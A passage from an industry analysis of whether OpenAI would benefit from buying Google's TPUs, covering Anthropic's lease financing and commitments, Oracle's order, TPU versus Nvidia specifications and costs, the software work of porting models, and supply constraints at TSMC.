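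3. Each note normally carries 9% interest a year. Anthropic doesn't pay this interest in cash every quarter. Broadcom adds it to the debt, so later interest is charged on a larger sum.
4. For notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period", the rate is 13%.

If Anthropic covered a $1 billion fee with a note at 9%, it would owe about $1.09 billion after one year and $1.31 billion after three. At 13%, it would owe $1.47 billion after three years.

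Reuters called the arrangement a loan in *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, carried by KSL. Broadcom never hands over any money, but the description is fair because Broadcom lets Anthropic use the machines before paying for them and bears the loss if Anthropic can't pay later.

Outside investors have financed other TPUs for Anthropic. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt for a company created solely to buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. The chips were reportedly going to data centres in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. The purchase has since gone through. The company now has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

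Under the structure reported in June, Broadcom would cover part of the loss for the lenders with the first claim on the chips if Anthropic stopped paying and the used TPUs sold for too little to repay them. Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio is similar but protects the value of the buildings. Chips are riskier to guarantee because newer models can make them obsolete within a few years.

A customer that gets TPUs this way doesn't have to run them itself. Anthropic leases chips and places them in dedicated facilities that other firms operate for it, an arrangement it calls "Anthropic Direct". The first of these data centres opened in 2026, and Anthropic names Fluidstack as a provider of development and operating services, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

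| Arrangement | Who owns the TPUs | Who runs them |
|---|---|---|
| Rental from Google Cloud | Google | Google |
| Anthropic's lease from Broadcom | Broadcom, as the lessor | A firm working for Anthropic, at its dedicated sites |
| Anthropic's lease from the investors' company | The investors' company | Probably the same kind of operator |
| Oracle's cloud | Oracle, according to The Information | Oracle |

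IEEE ComSoc mentions a further route, a cloud computing joint venture with Blackstone through which Google also sells TPUs.

It is unclear how Google and Broadcom divide the money from Anthropic's leases. IEEE ComSoc counts Anthropic as a direct customer of Google, but part of Anthropic's rent goes to Broadcom and part to the company that Apollo and Blackstone helped finance, so the rent can't all be counted as Google's revenue.

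OpenAI could use similar arrangements to get TPUs without paying the full price up front, though nobody has reported such a plan. It could lease them from Broadcom, which already works with it on Jalapeño, or from a company that investors set up for the purpose.

### How much Anthropic has committed to TPUs

Anthropic disclosed its commitments on 26 October 2026, the day before The Information's article, when it filed to sell shares to the public. Parekh adds up three of them and arrives at roughly $400 billion or more:

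| Item | Amount | What Anthropic has promised |
|---|---|---|
| Leases of TPU systems through Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Five-year leases, all of them for TPUs |
| Google Cloud | $114.5 billion | Minimum spending; the TPU portion is not stated |
| Further TPU computing, 2028 to 2031 | $125 billion to $150 billion | An estimate of possible spending with Google and other providers |
| Total | $401 billion to $426 billion | |

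This total is an upper estimate because it counts the whole Google Cloud contract as TPU spending. Google Cloud also rents out Nvidia GPUs and sells storage and other services. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) describes the contract as a hosting deal, so part of the money may pay for space, power and operations.

The estimate for 2028 to 2031 is the most uncertain part of the total. Anthropic left it out of its table of obligations, and the company's needs could change a great deal before then. Without it, the total falls to about $276 billion. The total is $161.2 billion if it includes only the leases through Broadcom, the only part that is both signed and entirely for TPUs.

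Anthropic's minimum spending with Google Cloud has since risen to $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, according to the version of the filing it submitted on 2 November. If Anthropic spends less than that, it has to pay Google the difference, Sean reports.

Parekh also puts Anthropic's computing commitments at close to $800 billion and calculates that TPUs account for about half of them. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the amended filing raised the total to $895.4 billion. If the Broadcom leases stayed at $161.2 billion, they and the new Google minimum would make up about 32% of that. This share is smaller than Parekh's mainly because it leaves out the estimate for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic also left out of its own table.

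Global Data Center Hub warns that several of the measures in Anthropic's original filing overlap, so they cannot simply be added together. The $42 billion of Broadcom notes clearly does not belong in the total, because the notes are a way of paying rent and not an additional purchase.

Google also invests in Anthropic, and it can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets (Rijo). Some of the money Anthropic spends on TPUs may therefore have come from Google. This makes Anthropic's orders a less independent sign of demand than an order from OpenAI would be.

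Despite these reservations, Anthropic's orders show that Google and Broadcom will commit gigawatts of TPUs to a company whose models compete with Google's, so a very large order from OpenAI would have a precedent.

### Oracle's order

Oracle (2026) and Google announced on 27 October that Oracle's cloud would offer TPUs. Google had until then supplied outside hosts such as Fluidstack, but Oracle is a hyperscaler that competes with Google for large cloud customers. Google said it made the move because demand for AI computing exceeds what any single cloud provider can house, according to EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026).

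Oracle is buying the chips, according to The Information's account, which Parekh cites. Installation starts in 2027 and will continue over several years.

Oracle will offer both of Google's eighth-generation chips, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference, according to Parekh, who cites Oracle's announcement. A day earlier, EconoTimes had reported that the models, capacity and price were undisclosed. Without a capacity figure, nobody outside the companies can tell whether Oracle's order is large enough to include a substantial amount for OpenAI.

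Oracle also plans to install Cerebras chips alongside Jalapeño, Deutscher reports, so it will be able to offer OpenAI several kinds of accelerator besides Nvidia's. That makes Oracle a convenient place for OpenAI to use TPUs, but other Oracle customers might want them too.

### Alphabet's third-quarter results

Alphabet published its results for July to September on 28 October. They were the first since the start of hardware deliveries to cover a full quarter of TPU sales. Parekh gives the main figures, which can be compared with those Alphabet reported for the first quarter, before any deliveries:

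| | January to March 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud revenue | $20.0 billion | $30.7 billion |
| Growth on a year earlier | 63% | 103% |
| Google Cloud operating income | $6.6 billion | $11.1 billion |
| Alphabet's capital spending | $35.7 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Alphabet's free cash flow | $10.1 billion | Negative |
| Forecast of capital spending for 2026 | $180 billion to $190 billion | $195 billion to $205 billion |

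Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that cloud growth had already reached 82% in the second quarter. Alphabet did not say how much of the third quarter's growth came from TPU sales.

By a rough estimate from Nowak's August forecast, 0.3 gigawatts at $26 billion per gigawatt would bring in about $8 billion in the second half of the year. If half of that came in the third quarter, TPU sales would have made up about 13% of cloud revenue and about 25% of its increase over the previous year. The true figure could be well above or below that, since a few large shipments can move from one quarter to the next. Either way, most of the growth probably came from cloud services.

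The capital spending is mainly for Google's own data centres, including the TPUs it rents out. Companies normally record machines they intend to sell as inventory, separately from capital spending. Selling TPUs can therefore bring in revenue without adding to Google's capital spending the way renting them out does. Alphabet nevertheless expects its capital spending to rise significantly again in 2027.

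Investors may not learn from such results whether OpenAI has become a customer. Alphabet's 2026 filings with the US securities regulator refer even to Anthropic only as "a private company", according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Anthropic's minimum payments to Google come to about $16.5 billion a year, or 4% of Alphabet's revenue. Broadcom named Anthropic in a filing in April, but Anthropic's orders are far larger relative to Broadcom's revenue. If Alphabet treats OpenAI the same way, a filing by Broadcom or OpenAI might be the first to reveal an order.

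### Nearly 100 customers

On 9 November, Vahdat said Google had nearly 100 TPU customers, including leading AI labs, trading firms, retailers and universities. In April, Pichai had named the AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab, the trading firm Hudson River Trading and the robot maker Boston Dynamics as customers.

The count includes both customers who rent TPUs in Google's cloud and those who install them in their own data centres. Since Google offered hardware only to a select group, most of the 100 probably rent. Vahdat did not say how many had bought machines, or whether OpenAI was one of the labs.

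## The chips on offer and the work of moving OpenAI's models to them

It is not publicly known which TPUs OpenAI would buy. Google announced its eighth generation in April 2026 with two chips, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. On 9 November, two weeks after the first report of OpenAI's plan, Google added the 8tx for confidential computing and the 8i Max for long inputs.

### The eighth-generation TPUs

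The 8t keeps the torus network of earlier TPUs, which works well when chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours, as they do in much of training. The 8i uses a different network, Boardfly, which links boards of four chips into small groups and connects the groups through optical switches. According to Gupta and Mugazambi, data in a 1,024-chip system crosses at most 7 links with Boardfly, compared with 16 in a torus.

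Short paths help with mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks called experts and use only a few for each token. Those experts may be on any chip in the system. ServeTheHome reports that at the 2026 Hot Chips conference, Google described the extra network traffic from these models as a new bottleneck.

The 8i Max combines two 8i chips in one package, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*. The 8tx uses the same silicon as the 8t but with AMD host processors. It also has a secure enclave, which isolates data and model weights while the chip processes them (Dotson (2026), in *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family*). Google designed the 8tx for governments and regulated companies, but isolating weights could also appeal to an AI lab running its models in a competitor's data centre.

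The table compares these chips with Rubin, Nvidia's current GPU, using specifications from Gupta and Mugazambi and from Nvidia. One petaflops is a thousand trillion calculations per second.

| Chip | Main purpose | Speed with four-bit numbers (petaflops) | HBM (gigabytes) | HBM bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Chips per system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU 8t | Training | 12.6 | 216 | 6.5 | 9,600 |
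| TPU 8i | Inference | 10.1 | 288 | 8.6 | 1,152 |
| TPU 8tx | Confidential inference | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| TPU 8i Max | Inference with long inputs | About 20.2 | Not published | About 17.2 | Not published |
| Nvidia Rubin | Training and inference | 35, or 50 with sparsity | 288 | 19.2 | 72 |

Tom's Hardware calculated the 8i Max figures by doubling those of the 8i. Nvidia's figure of 50 petaflops assumes that the chip can skip some multiplications by zero, so 35 is safer for comparison. At 35 petaflops, one Rubin GPU is about 2.8 times as fast as an 8t and 3.5 times as fast as an 8i.

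The gap may be smaller with eight-bit numbers. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* lists a full 8i system at 11.6 exaflops at eight-bit precision, which works out to 10.1 petaflops per chip, the same as Google's four-bit figure. Either the 8i handles both formats at the same speed or one of the labels is wrong. If the eight-bit figure is right, Rubin is only about 1.7 times as fast as the 8i in that format.

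Google also chose an older type of high-bandwidth memory than Nvidia did, apparently to reduce cost and manufacturing problems, according to Tom's Hardware. The 8t's memory is 11.5% slower than that of its predecessor, Ironwood. This is a reasonable tradeoff in a training chip, because arithmetic speed usually limits training more than memory speed does.

Google makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. A full 8t system can compute at 121 exaflops with four-bit numbers and has two petabytes of shared memory, according to Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs*. Matching that speed would take 48 Rubin racks, or 3,456 GPUs. Each Rubin GPU can exchange 3 terabytes per second with others in its rack, but only 0.45 with GPUs in other racks. A customer with a very large training job might therefore prefer TPUs.

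Rubin systems had shipped by 17 November, according to Nvidia's quarterly results. That month, Tom's Hardware listed all four eighth-generation TPUs as "coming soon" and noted that Google had given no prices or shipping dates for the two newest. The older Ironwood chip was already generally available, according to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*, so OpenAI could also order that.

### How memory limits the speed of an answer

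A simple division gives the highest speed at which a chip can answer a single request:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

OpenAI does not publish the sizes of its leading models, so this example uses an invented model with 200 billion weights, each stored in half a byte. The model uses every weight for every token, so the chip must read 100 gigabytes per token.

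| Chip | Calculation | Maximum tokens per second for one request |
|---|---|---|
| TPU 8t | 6,528 ÷ 100 | 65 |
| TPU 8i | 8,601 ÷ 100 | 86 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 19,200 ÷ 100 | 192 |

Serving one request at a time would be very expensive, so operators batch conversations, and the chip reads the weights once for the whole batch. It must still read each conversation's own store of intermediate results. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each store takes up one gigabyte and an 8i costs $2 an hour.

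| Conversations at once | Data read per step (gigabytes) | Time per step (milliseconds) | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 11.7 | 85 | 85 | $6.52 |
| 10 | 110 | 12.8 | 78 | 782 | $0.71 |
| 100 | 200 | 23.3 | 43 | 4,300 | $0.13 |
| 188 | 288 | 33.5 | 30 | 5,600 | $0.10 |

With 188 conversations, the weights and the conversations' stored data fill the 8i's memory. Each user's answer arrives about a third as fast as it would if the chip served only that user, but a token costs about one sixty-fifth as much. Most of the saving comes from the first 100 conversations. After that, the chip spends more time reading the conversations' data than reading the weights. Multiplying by the weights for all 188 tokens would take only about 7 milliseconds at the 8i's rated speed, so reading from memory is still the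 bottleneck.

Rubin has the same amount of memory, so it could hold the same 188 conversations and serve them 2.2 times as fast. In this example, the 8i would do the same work for less money only if it cost less than about 45% as much per hour as Rubin.

Real systems differ from the example in several ways. With a mixture-of-experts model, the chips read fewer weights for a single token, but a batch of different conversations uses more of the experts, so batching saves less. Operators can also use speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens and the main model checks them in one pass. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) explains that each reading of the weights can then produce more than one token without changing the quality of the answer.

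### Cost comparisons with Nvidia's chips

In September 2026, Ibarra and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, which also tested Jalapeño, published what they describe as the first third-party inference results for Ironwood on the firm's InferenceX benchmark. They compared Ironwood with Nvidia's B200 and B300, using the open model Qwen3.5 397B in eight-bit format. The prompts and answers were as long as in OpenAI's tests of Jalapeño, and the cost figures cover both prompts and answers.

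| Measure | Ironwood | Nvidia B200 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per million tokens at 100 tokens per second per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Cost per million tokens with a median response time of 20 seconds | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |
| Tokens per second per chip at 20 tokens per second per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Average wait for the first token at that setting | 5.41 seconds | 3.75 seconds | 2.40 seconds |

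At the slowest speed per user, Ironwood produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300. Its advantage was smaller at most other settings, and the B200 was cheaper at response times of around 30 seconds.

SemiAnalysis ran the benchmark, and engineers from Google and Inferact, a start-up that develops software for serving models, tuned the TPU software. It is unclear who paid for the work. SemiAnalysis sells the cost estimates used in the comparison, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to them, but no obvious commercial interest in a result that favors Google.

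The comparison depends more on the cost estimates than on the measured speeds. The published ratios imply that SemiAnalysis assumed hourly costs of about $1.21 for an outside buyer's Ironwood chip, $1.73 for a B200 and $2.26 for a B300. If OpenAI paid more than about $1.82 an hour for Ironwood, the B200 would be cheaper even at the setting that favours Google most. The test supports the claim that TPUs can be cheaper, but OpenAI's saving would depend on the price it paid, which nobody has published.

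Nvidia did better in two other comparisons. Its GPUs were still ahead when using four-bit numbers, which Ironwood does not support natively, although the smaller format reduces quality somewhat. Nvidia's GB300 rack also gave about 30% more performance per dollar than Ironwood at medium response times. That rack used separate groups of chips for reading prompts and writing answers. Google does the same for its own Gemini models, but in September its software for outside customers could not yet do this efficiently.

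The companies' claims for their newest chips are harder to compare, partly because each company uses its own older hardware as the baseline. Google claims up to 80% more inference per dollar for the 8i than for Ironwood, and up to 2.7 times as much training per dollar for the 8t. Nvidia claims that Rubin costs a tenth as much per token as the GB200, an earlier rack system, when running a different open model with much longer prompts and answers. Nvidia notes that its figure may change.

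As a rough calculation, if the 8i gave 1.8 times as much inference per dollar as Ironwood, and Ironwood gave 1.5 times as much as the B200, the 8i would give 2.7 times as much as the B200. Rubin would have to improve on the B200 by more than that to beat the 8i, and Nvidia claims a far larger gain, tenfold over the GB200. Ironwood's lead over older GPUs is therefore weak evidence about the chips OpenAI would receive in 2027. There is no known independent test of the 8i against Rubin, or of the 8t in training.

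### What OpenAI would have to change

A model's weights are numbers that can be moved to another chip as a file. Most of the work is in adapting the software that uses them.

OpenAI would need new kernels, the hand-tuned programs that each run a single operation. Engineers write TPU kernels in a language called Pallas and have to fit each operation to the chip's large multiplication grid. Ironwood's grid has 256 columns. If a matrix is only 64 columns wide, the compiler fills the other 192 with zeros, and three quarters of the grid does useless work. A GPU multiplies in much smaller blocks, so it wastes almost no work on the same matrix.

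This problem affects at least one of OpenAI's designs. The attention layers, in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, split their work into parts called heads. In OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models, each head has a width of 64, so Ironwood can use at most 25% of its grid for the main attention multiplications, according to Ibarra and colleagues. The limit doesn't apply to the models' other layers. OpenAI hasn't published the head widths of its leading models. It can't easily change the widths in a finished model, but it could design its next one with widths that suit TPUs.

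Google's compiler, XLA, also works differently in that it prepares a program in advance for inputs of particular sizes, and the chip pads smaller inputs to fit. In one test with 64 simultaneous requests, Google's engineers sized the request records for the requests actually in progress instead of the maximum number. Output rose about 8%, from 2,328 to 2,516 tokens per second per chip.

OpenAI would also have to divide its models across chips in a new way, which can be difficult. In Qwen3.5, for example, each attention layer has 32 query heads that share two sets of stored data. Eight processors can take four query heads each, but the two sets of data do not divide evenly among them. Copying the data solves this but uses more memory. Google's engineers added another solution, in which each processor handles the attention for different conversations and stores both sets of data for those conversations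 only.

Communication between chips needs similar attention. In the DeepSeek-V3 model, Google's engineers merged two small exchanges of data into one, which saved 80 microseconds in each of 58 layers, or up to 4.6 milliseconds each time the model ran. That is equal to a fifth of the 23 milliseconds per step in the earlier example with 100 conversations.

Finally, OpenAI would have to check that its models still gave the right answers. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. If a computer rounds to three digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A TPU and a GPU add long lists of numbers in different orders, so small differences are normal, and engineers have to distinguish them from real faults.

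A model can run on a new chip without crashing and still give worse answers, as happened in Anthropic's TPU service. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that some steps in choosing Claude's next word had run at different numerical precision from others, so the most likely word sometimes dropped out of consideration. A workaround hid the problem for months. When Anthropic removed the workaround, it exposed a second fault in the TPU compiler.

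### What TorchTPU removes and what it leaves

Google released TorchTPU in October 2026 to make this move easier. It lets developers run programs written in PyTorch, the most popular framework for building AI models, directly on TPUs. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Google unveils TorchTPU in a push to break Nvidia's stranglehold* that PyTorch's early developers designed it around Nvidia's GPUs, and that by some accounts more than 85% of AI applications use it.

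PyTorch programs could already run on TPUs, but only through less direct routes. One route, TorchAX, translated PyTorch operations into those of JAX, Google's own framework. vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, relied on TorchAX for models without a JAX version. Ibarra and colleagues write that the translation layers caused many problems. TorchTPU replaces TorchAX, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*, and is also due to replace PyTorch/XLA, an older route.

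| Part of the move | What TorchTPU makes easier | What OpenAI would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Model code | Developers can keep PyTorch code and select the TPU as the device | Adapt matrix widths that fit the grid badly |
| Kernels | PyTorch programs can call existing TPU kernels | Write and tune kernels for its own operations |
| Compiler | Developers can run code step by step to find errors, then compile it with PyTorch's usual command | Arrange the work to suit XLA, which still produces the final program |
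| Division across chips | Familiar PyTorch tools for distributed work are available | Choose a division that suits the TPU network |
| Numerical checks | Engineers can run the same model code on both chips and compare results | Test the answers and investigate differences |

Wheatley reports that developers can move existing models with a few configuration changes and no rewriting. That may be enough to get a model running, but Ibarra and colleagues expect that running it cheaply will still require custom kernels. A company that spends billions of dollars on inference would care mostly about the cost of running its models.

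OpenAI may also benefit less from TorchTPU than a smaller company would. Google developed it with the makers of vLLM and SGLang, another open-source serving program, so users of those programs are spared much of the integration work. OpenAI probably serves its leading models with its own software, so it would have to do that work itself. It is not publicly known how much of OpenAI's code is ordinary PyTorch.

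### Nvidia's argument about flexibility

Nvidia has not responded publicly to OpenAI's plan, but it has argued against specialised chips in general. In November 2025, it claimed to be a generation ahead and said that its platform runs every AI model and is more versatile than chips designed for particular AI frameworks or functions. In its November 2026 results, it called Vera Rubin "the most versatile and advanced computing platform ever built".

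The evidence on matrix widths supports part of this argument. Researchers can try unusual designs on a GPU with little loss of speed, but the same designs may need new kernels on a TPU. vLLM and SGLang developers also focus on Nvidia when preparing to support a new model on its release day. Google itself offers Rubin in its cloud because, it says, "one size doesn't fit all".

The argument is weaker for a company like OpenAI, which runs a small number of models at very high volume and can recover the cost of tuning each one for a particular chip through cheaper inference. Nvidia's software advantage is also shrinking. Amazon announced TorchNeuron, a similar product for its Trainium chips, in the same week as TorchTPU, and it has contributed code that makes several PyTorch features less dependent on Nvidia's GPUs, according to Wheatley. OpenAI is already hiring engineers to optimise models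 for Trainium, and some of what they learn should carry over to TPUs.

### Anthropic's experience with three kinds of chip

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Nvidia's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs. This is the best evidence that OpenAI could run its models on TPUs too, because Anthropic's models are similar in size and also serve many users. Ibarra and colleagues put Anthropic's TPU commitment at more than one million chips, with at least 400,000 bought and 600,000 rented. Anthropic uses the TPUs mainly for training but also for inference.

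Other companies also combine different chips. Van Greunen, Basile and Ko (2026), who work on PyTorch at Meta and on TorchTPU at Google, call mixed fleets "the new standard". They have an interest in promoting software for such fleets, but OpenAI's contracts fit their description.

The move could be slow for OpenAI even though Anthropic has succeeded with TPUs, because Anthropic has worked with them for years and could design its models with them in mind. OpenAI used TPUs for GPT-2, but that model was tiny by current standards, and OpenAI says it was only testing TPUs in mid-2025.

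There is no public figure for what Anthropic spends on supporting three platforms. Google's work on Qwen3.5 gives a partial idea of the labour, since preparing that one model for inference took hundreds of engineering hours, even with engineers who knew the chip well. At an assumed $500 an hour, 1,000 hours would cost $500,000. At the $26 billion per gigawatt in Morgan Stanley's forecast, a 20-megawatt TPU trial would cost about $520 million, roughly a thousand times as much.

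OpenAI's bill would be larger, because it has several models and would also have to support training if it used TPUs for that. Its engineers would also repeat some of the work for every new model and chip. Wages would probably still be a small part of the cost of a large order. Delay could cost much more, because expensive TPUs could stand idle while engineers prepare a model. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a model with suitable dimensions takes weeks to prepare, while one that fits badly first needs new kernels just to match a GPU.

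OpenAI might shorten the wait by using AI to write some of the kernels, as it did for Jalapeño. But Jalapeño's designers worked at OpenAI. On a TPU, OpenAI would depend on Google's documentation and compiler, and probably on help from Google's engineers. It would then have to decide how much to tell a competitor about the structure of its models.

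## Whether buying from Google serves OpenAI

OpenAI has not publicly given a reason for buying TPUs, so any explanation is an inference from its circumstances. The news agency 财联社 infers that OpenAI is responding to rising inference costs, a huge chip shortage, and the weak bargaining position and supply risk that come from depending on one company. Each motive is plausible but faces a serious objection.

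### More capacity soon

Bloomberg's article in Deccan Chronicle describes the purchase as part of a "multipronged bid" to add processing power quickly. But Google and Nvidia both depend on TSMC, which makes their processors and joins them to stacks of HBM in a packaging process called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* describes this process as one of the most constrained parts of the AI supply chain.

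TSMC was short of capacity throughout the second half of 2026. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in June that "customer demand has outstripped what we can supply" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). By September, TSMC's two most advanced processes and its CoWoS packaging were all in short supply, and Nvidia and Apple were taking most of the capacity (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*).

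In October, TSMC said demand exceeded supply even after allowing for limits on data-centre power and customers' finances. It expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. Wei was less definite on the same call. 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高*, reports Wei as saying that the gap was still large but that it was impossible to tell whether it would widen or narrow.

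TSMC benefits from looking indispensable. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that supply-chain sources took the October call as an assertion of TSMC's bargaining power. But TSMC is spending $60 billion to $64 billion on new capacity and equipment in 2026, and it would be unlikely to do so if it doubted the demand.

Some relief is coming. 张, in *台积电法说会*, gives the dates for new factories using the 3-nanometre process, on which TSMC makes Jalapeño and many other current AI chips:

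| Factory | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second factory | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, a further factory | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second factory | 2028 |

Packaging capacity also has to grow. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, cites market rumours that CoWoS output will reach 200,000 wafers a month or more in 2027, but reports that packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive. A machine ordered in November 2026 would arrive between June and August 2027 at the earliest.

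There is less public evidence on HBM. An analyst on TSMC's October call listed it among the possible bottlenecks, along with power, funding and packaging. Buying TPUs would not save HBM, since for the same rated four-bit speed, the 8t carries about twice as much as Nvidia's Rubin and the 8i about 3.5 times as much. Google uses an older type of HBM, which may help if the newest type is the hardest to get.

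Even so, buying TPUs could give OpenAI more AI chips without increasing the world's supply. In an invented example, TSMC can package 100 units of accelerators, and Nvidia gets 60 of them and Google gets 15. OpenAI receives a tenth of Nvidia's share, or six units.

| Case | OpenAI's units from Nvidia | OpenAI's units from Google | OpenAI's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI buys no TPUs | 6 | 0 | 6 |
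| Google sells OpenAI 3 of its 15 units | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| TSMC moves 3 units from Nvidia to Google, which sells them to OpenAI | 5.7 | 3 | 8.7 |

OpenAI gains either way, but someone else gets fewer chips. If Google sells from its existing allocation, that will be its own teams or its other customers. Kitson reports that Google's research teams have already had to wait for TPUs, so Google may not have many to spare.

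TSMC moves capacity between customers. Chen reported in September that Amazon's chip unit had recently gained 3-nanometre capacity. Morgan Stanley expects AMD to use more of TSMC's CoWoS packaging in 2027 and Nvidia's share to fall (Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*). Nvidia could still receive more packaging than before, because the total is growing.

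Buying from Google would probably get OpenAI more chips, but not before 2027, when TSMC expects to be short of capacity as well.

### Cheaper inference

When OpenAI rented TPUs in 2025, its reported aim was also to lower inference costs. TechRadar's *OpenAI looking beyond Nvidia's expensive GPUs* asked at the time whether the change would be as easy as swapping chips. OpenAI would have to adapt its software and keep supporting another platform, so it would be harder than that. Whether the savings cover the cost of this work depends largely on the size of the order.

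The following hypothetical comparison uses Morgan Stanley's implied price of $26 billion per gigawatt and assumes that GPUs doing the same work would cost 10% more. It also assumes that OpenAI employs 100 engineers for five years at $1 million per engineer per year, and that the chips last five years but sit idle for the first three months while the engineers prepare the models.

| | 20-megawatt trial | One gigawatt |
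|---|---|---|
| Price of the TPUs | $520 million | $26 billion |
| Saving compared with GPUs | $52 million | $2.6 billion |
| Cost of engineers | $500 million | $500 million |
| Cost of three idle months | $26 million | $1.3 billion |
| Result | Loss of $474 million | Gain of $800 million |

A trial could use fewer engineers, but it would still make little sense as a way to save money unless a larger order followed. At one gigawatt, OpenAI would break even if the GPUs cost about 7% more than the TPUs. In SemiAnalysis' tests, Ironwood's advantage over Nvidia's B200 was more than 7% at some settings and disappeared at others. TPUs might therefore save OpenAI money on only some of its services.

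OpenAI also has its own chip, Jalapeño, meant to make inference cheaper. If the chip performs as well in service as it did in tests, TPUs would be most useful for training, which Jalapeño can't do, or for inference until Broadcom can deliver enough Jalapeño chips. AMD's offer is also hard to match on price because its GPUs come with the share warrant.

Costs that Google and Nvidia share would not much affect OpenAI's choice between their chips. TSMC is considering raising prices for its CoWoS chip packaging by up to 20%, according to supply-chain reports it has not confirmed. An increase would raise costs for both companies, though the effect on each chip's final price could differ.

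### Bargaining power over Nvidia

OpenAI could benefit from a credible plan to buy TPUs even if it never bought any. Suppose a set of Nvidia systems costs $100 million, and TPUs could do the same work for $85 million plus $5 million in switching costs. OpenAI would then have no reason to pay Nvidia more than $90 million. Nvidia could afford that price, as its gross margin of 75% implies direct costs of about $25 million.

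At the prices Nvidia expects in Ohio, a 5% discount on 12 gigawatts of its hardware would save OpenAI $21 billion to $28 billion, roughly the price of a gigawatt of TPUs. A trial that lost several hundred million dollars would be a good investment if it persuaded Nvidia to offer such a discount.

The weakness of this argument is that Nvidia already can't meet demand, so if OpenAI cancelled an order, other customers would probably take the chips at full price. The threat should become more effective once the shortage eases. Until then, OpenAI might find it easier to get earlier deliveries or more financial support than a lower price.

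OpenAI also has several alternatives to Nvidia, including AMD, Amazon's Trainium and Jalapeño, so TPUs add less to its bargaining power than they would for a company that could buy only from Nvidia. The news would not have completely surprised Nvidia, because SemiAnalysis named OpenAI as a potential outside customer for TPUs in late 2025. OpenAI also gets many of its GPUs through cloud companies, which might keep some of any discount from Nvidia.

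Nvidia appeared more accommodating after the TPU story of 2025, but there is no public evidence that it has improved its terms since October 2026. The plan may still give OpenAI bargaining power, but no evidence shows that this was the motive.

### Protection against one supplier's delays

A second supplier helps if the first has a problem of its own, such as a design fault, but it helps much less if the problem is at TSMC. For example, suppose Nvidia and Google each have an independent 20% chance of a delay of their own, and there is a separate 10% chance of a disruption at TSMC that delays both. Buying from both instead of only Nvidia would cut the chance that all of OpenAI's supply is delayed from 28% to about 14%, and most of the remaining risk would come from TSMC.

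| Outcome | Nvidia only | Nvidia and Google |
|---|---|---|
| At least one delivery is late | 28% | 42.4% |
| Every delivery is late | 28% | 13.6% |

In this example, which uses invented probabilities, OpenAI would face late deliveries more often with two suppliers but would be less likely to have nothing arrive on time. TSMC accounts for 10 percentage points of the remaining 13.6% chance that nothing arrives on time. Buying from most of OpenAI's other chip suppliers wouldn't avoid that risk either, since Wei says every company in AI works with TSMC.

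In exchange, OpenAI would depend on a company that competes with ChatGPT. Google has to divide its TPUs among its Gemini models, its cloud and its hardware customers, and according to one employee, it withheld its most powerful chips from OpenAI in 2025. Google would also learn how much computing power its rival was adding, and when.

Anthropic has accepted a similar but much larger dependence on Google. But Google has invested in Anthropic and gains from its success, which gives Anthropic some protection that OpenAI would lack. Nvidia has a comparable interest in OpenAI through its $30 billion stake.

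Owning the chips would reduce the danger. Google could refuse to renew a rental agreement, but it couldn't take back machines that OpenAI had bought and installed elsewhere. OpenAI would still need Google for compiler updates, spare parts and the next generation of chips. It could limit that risk by agreeing on support terms in advance and by keeping its most important models able to run on Nvidia's GPUs, though it would then have to maintain versions for both kinds of chip.

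### LeMagIT's resale argument

According to the summary of a LeMagIT article, OpenAI instead wants more computing time to resell online, and it is doubtful that this strategy will be profitable.

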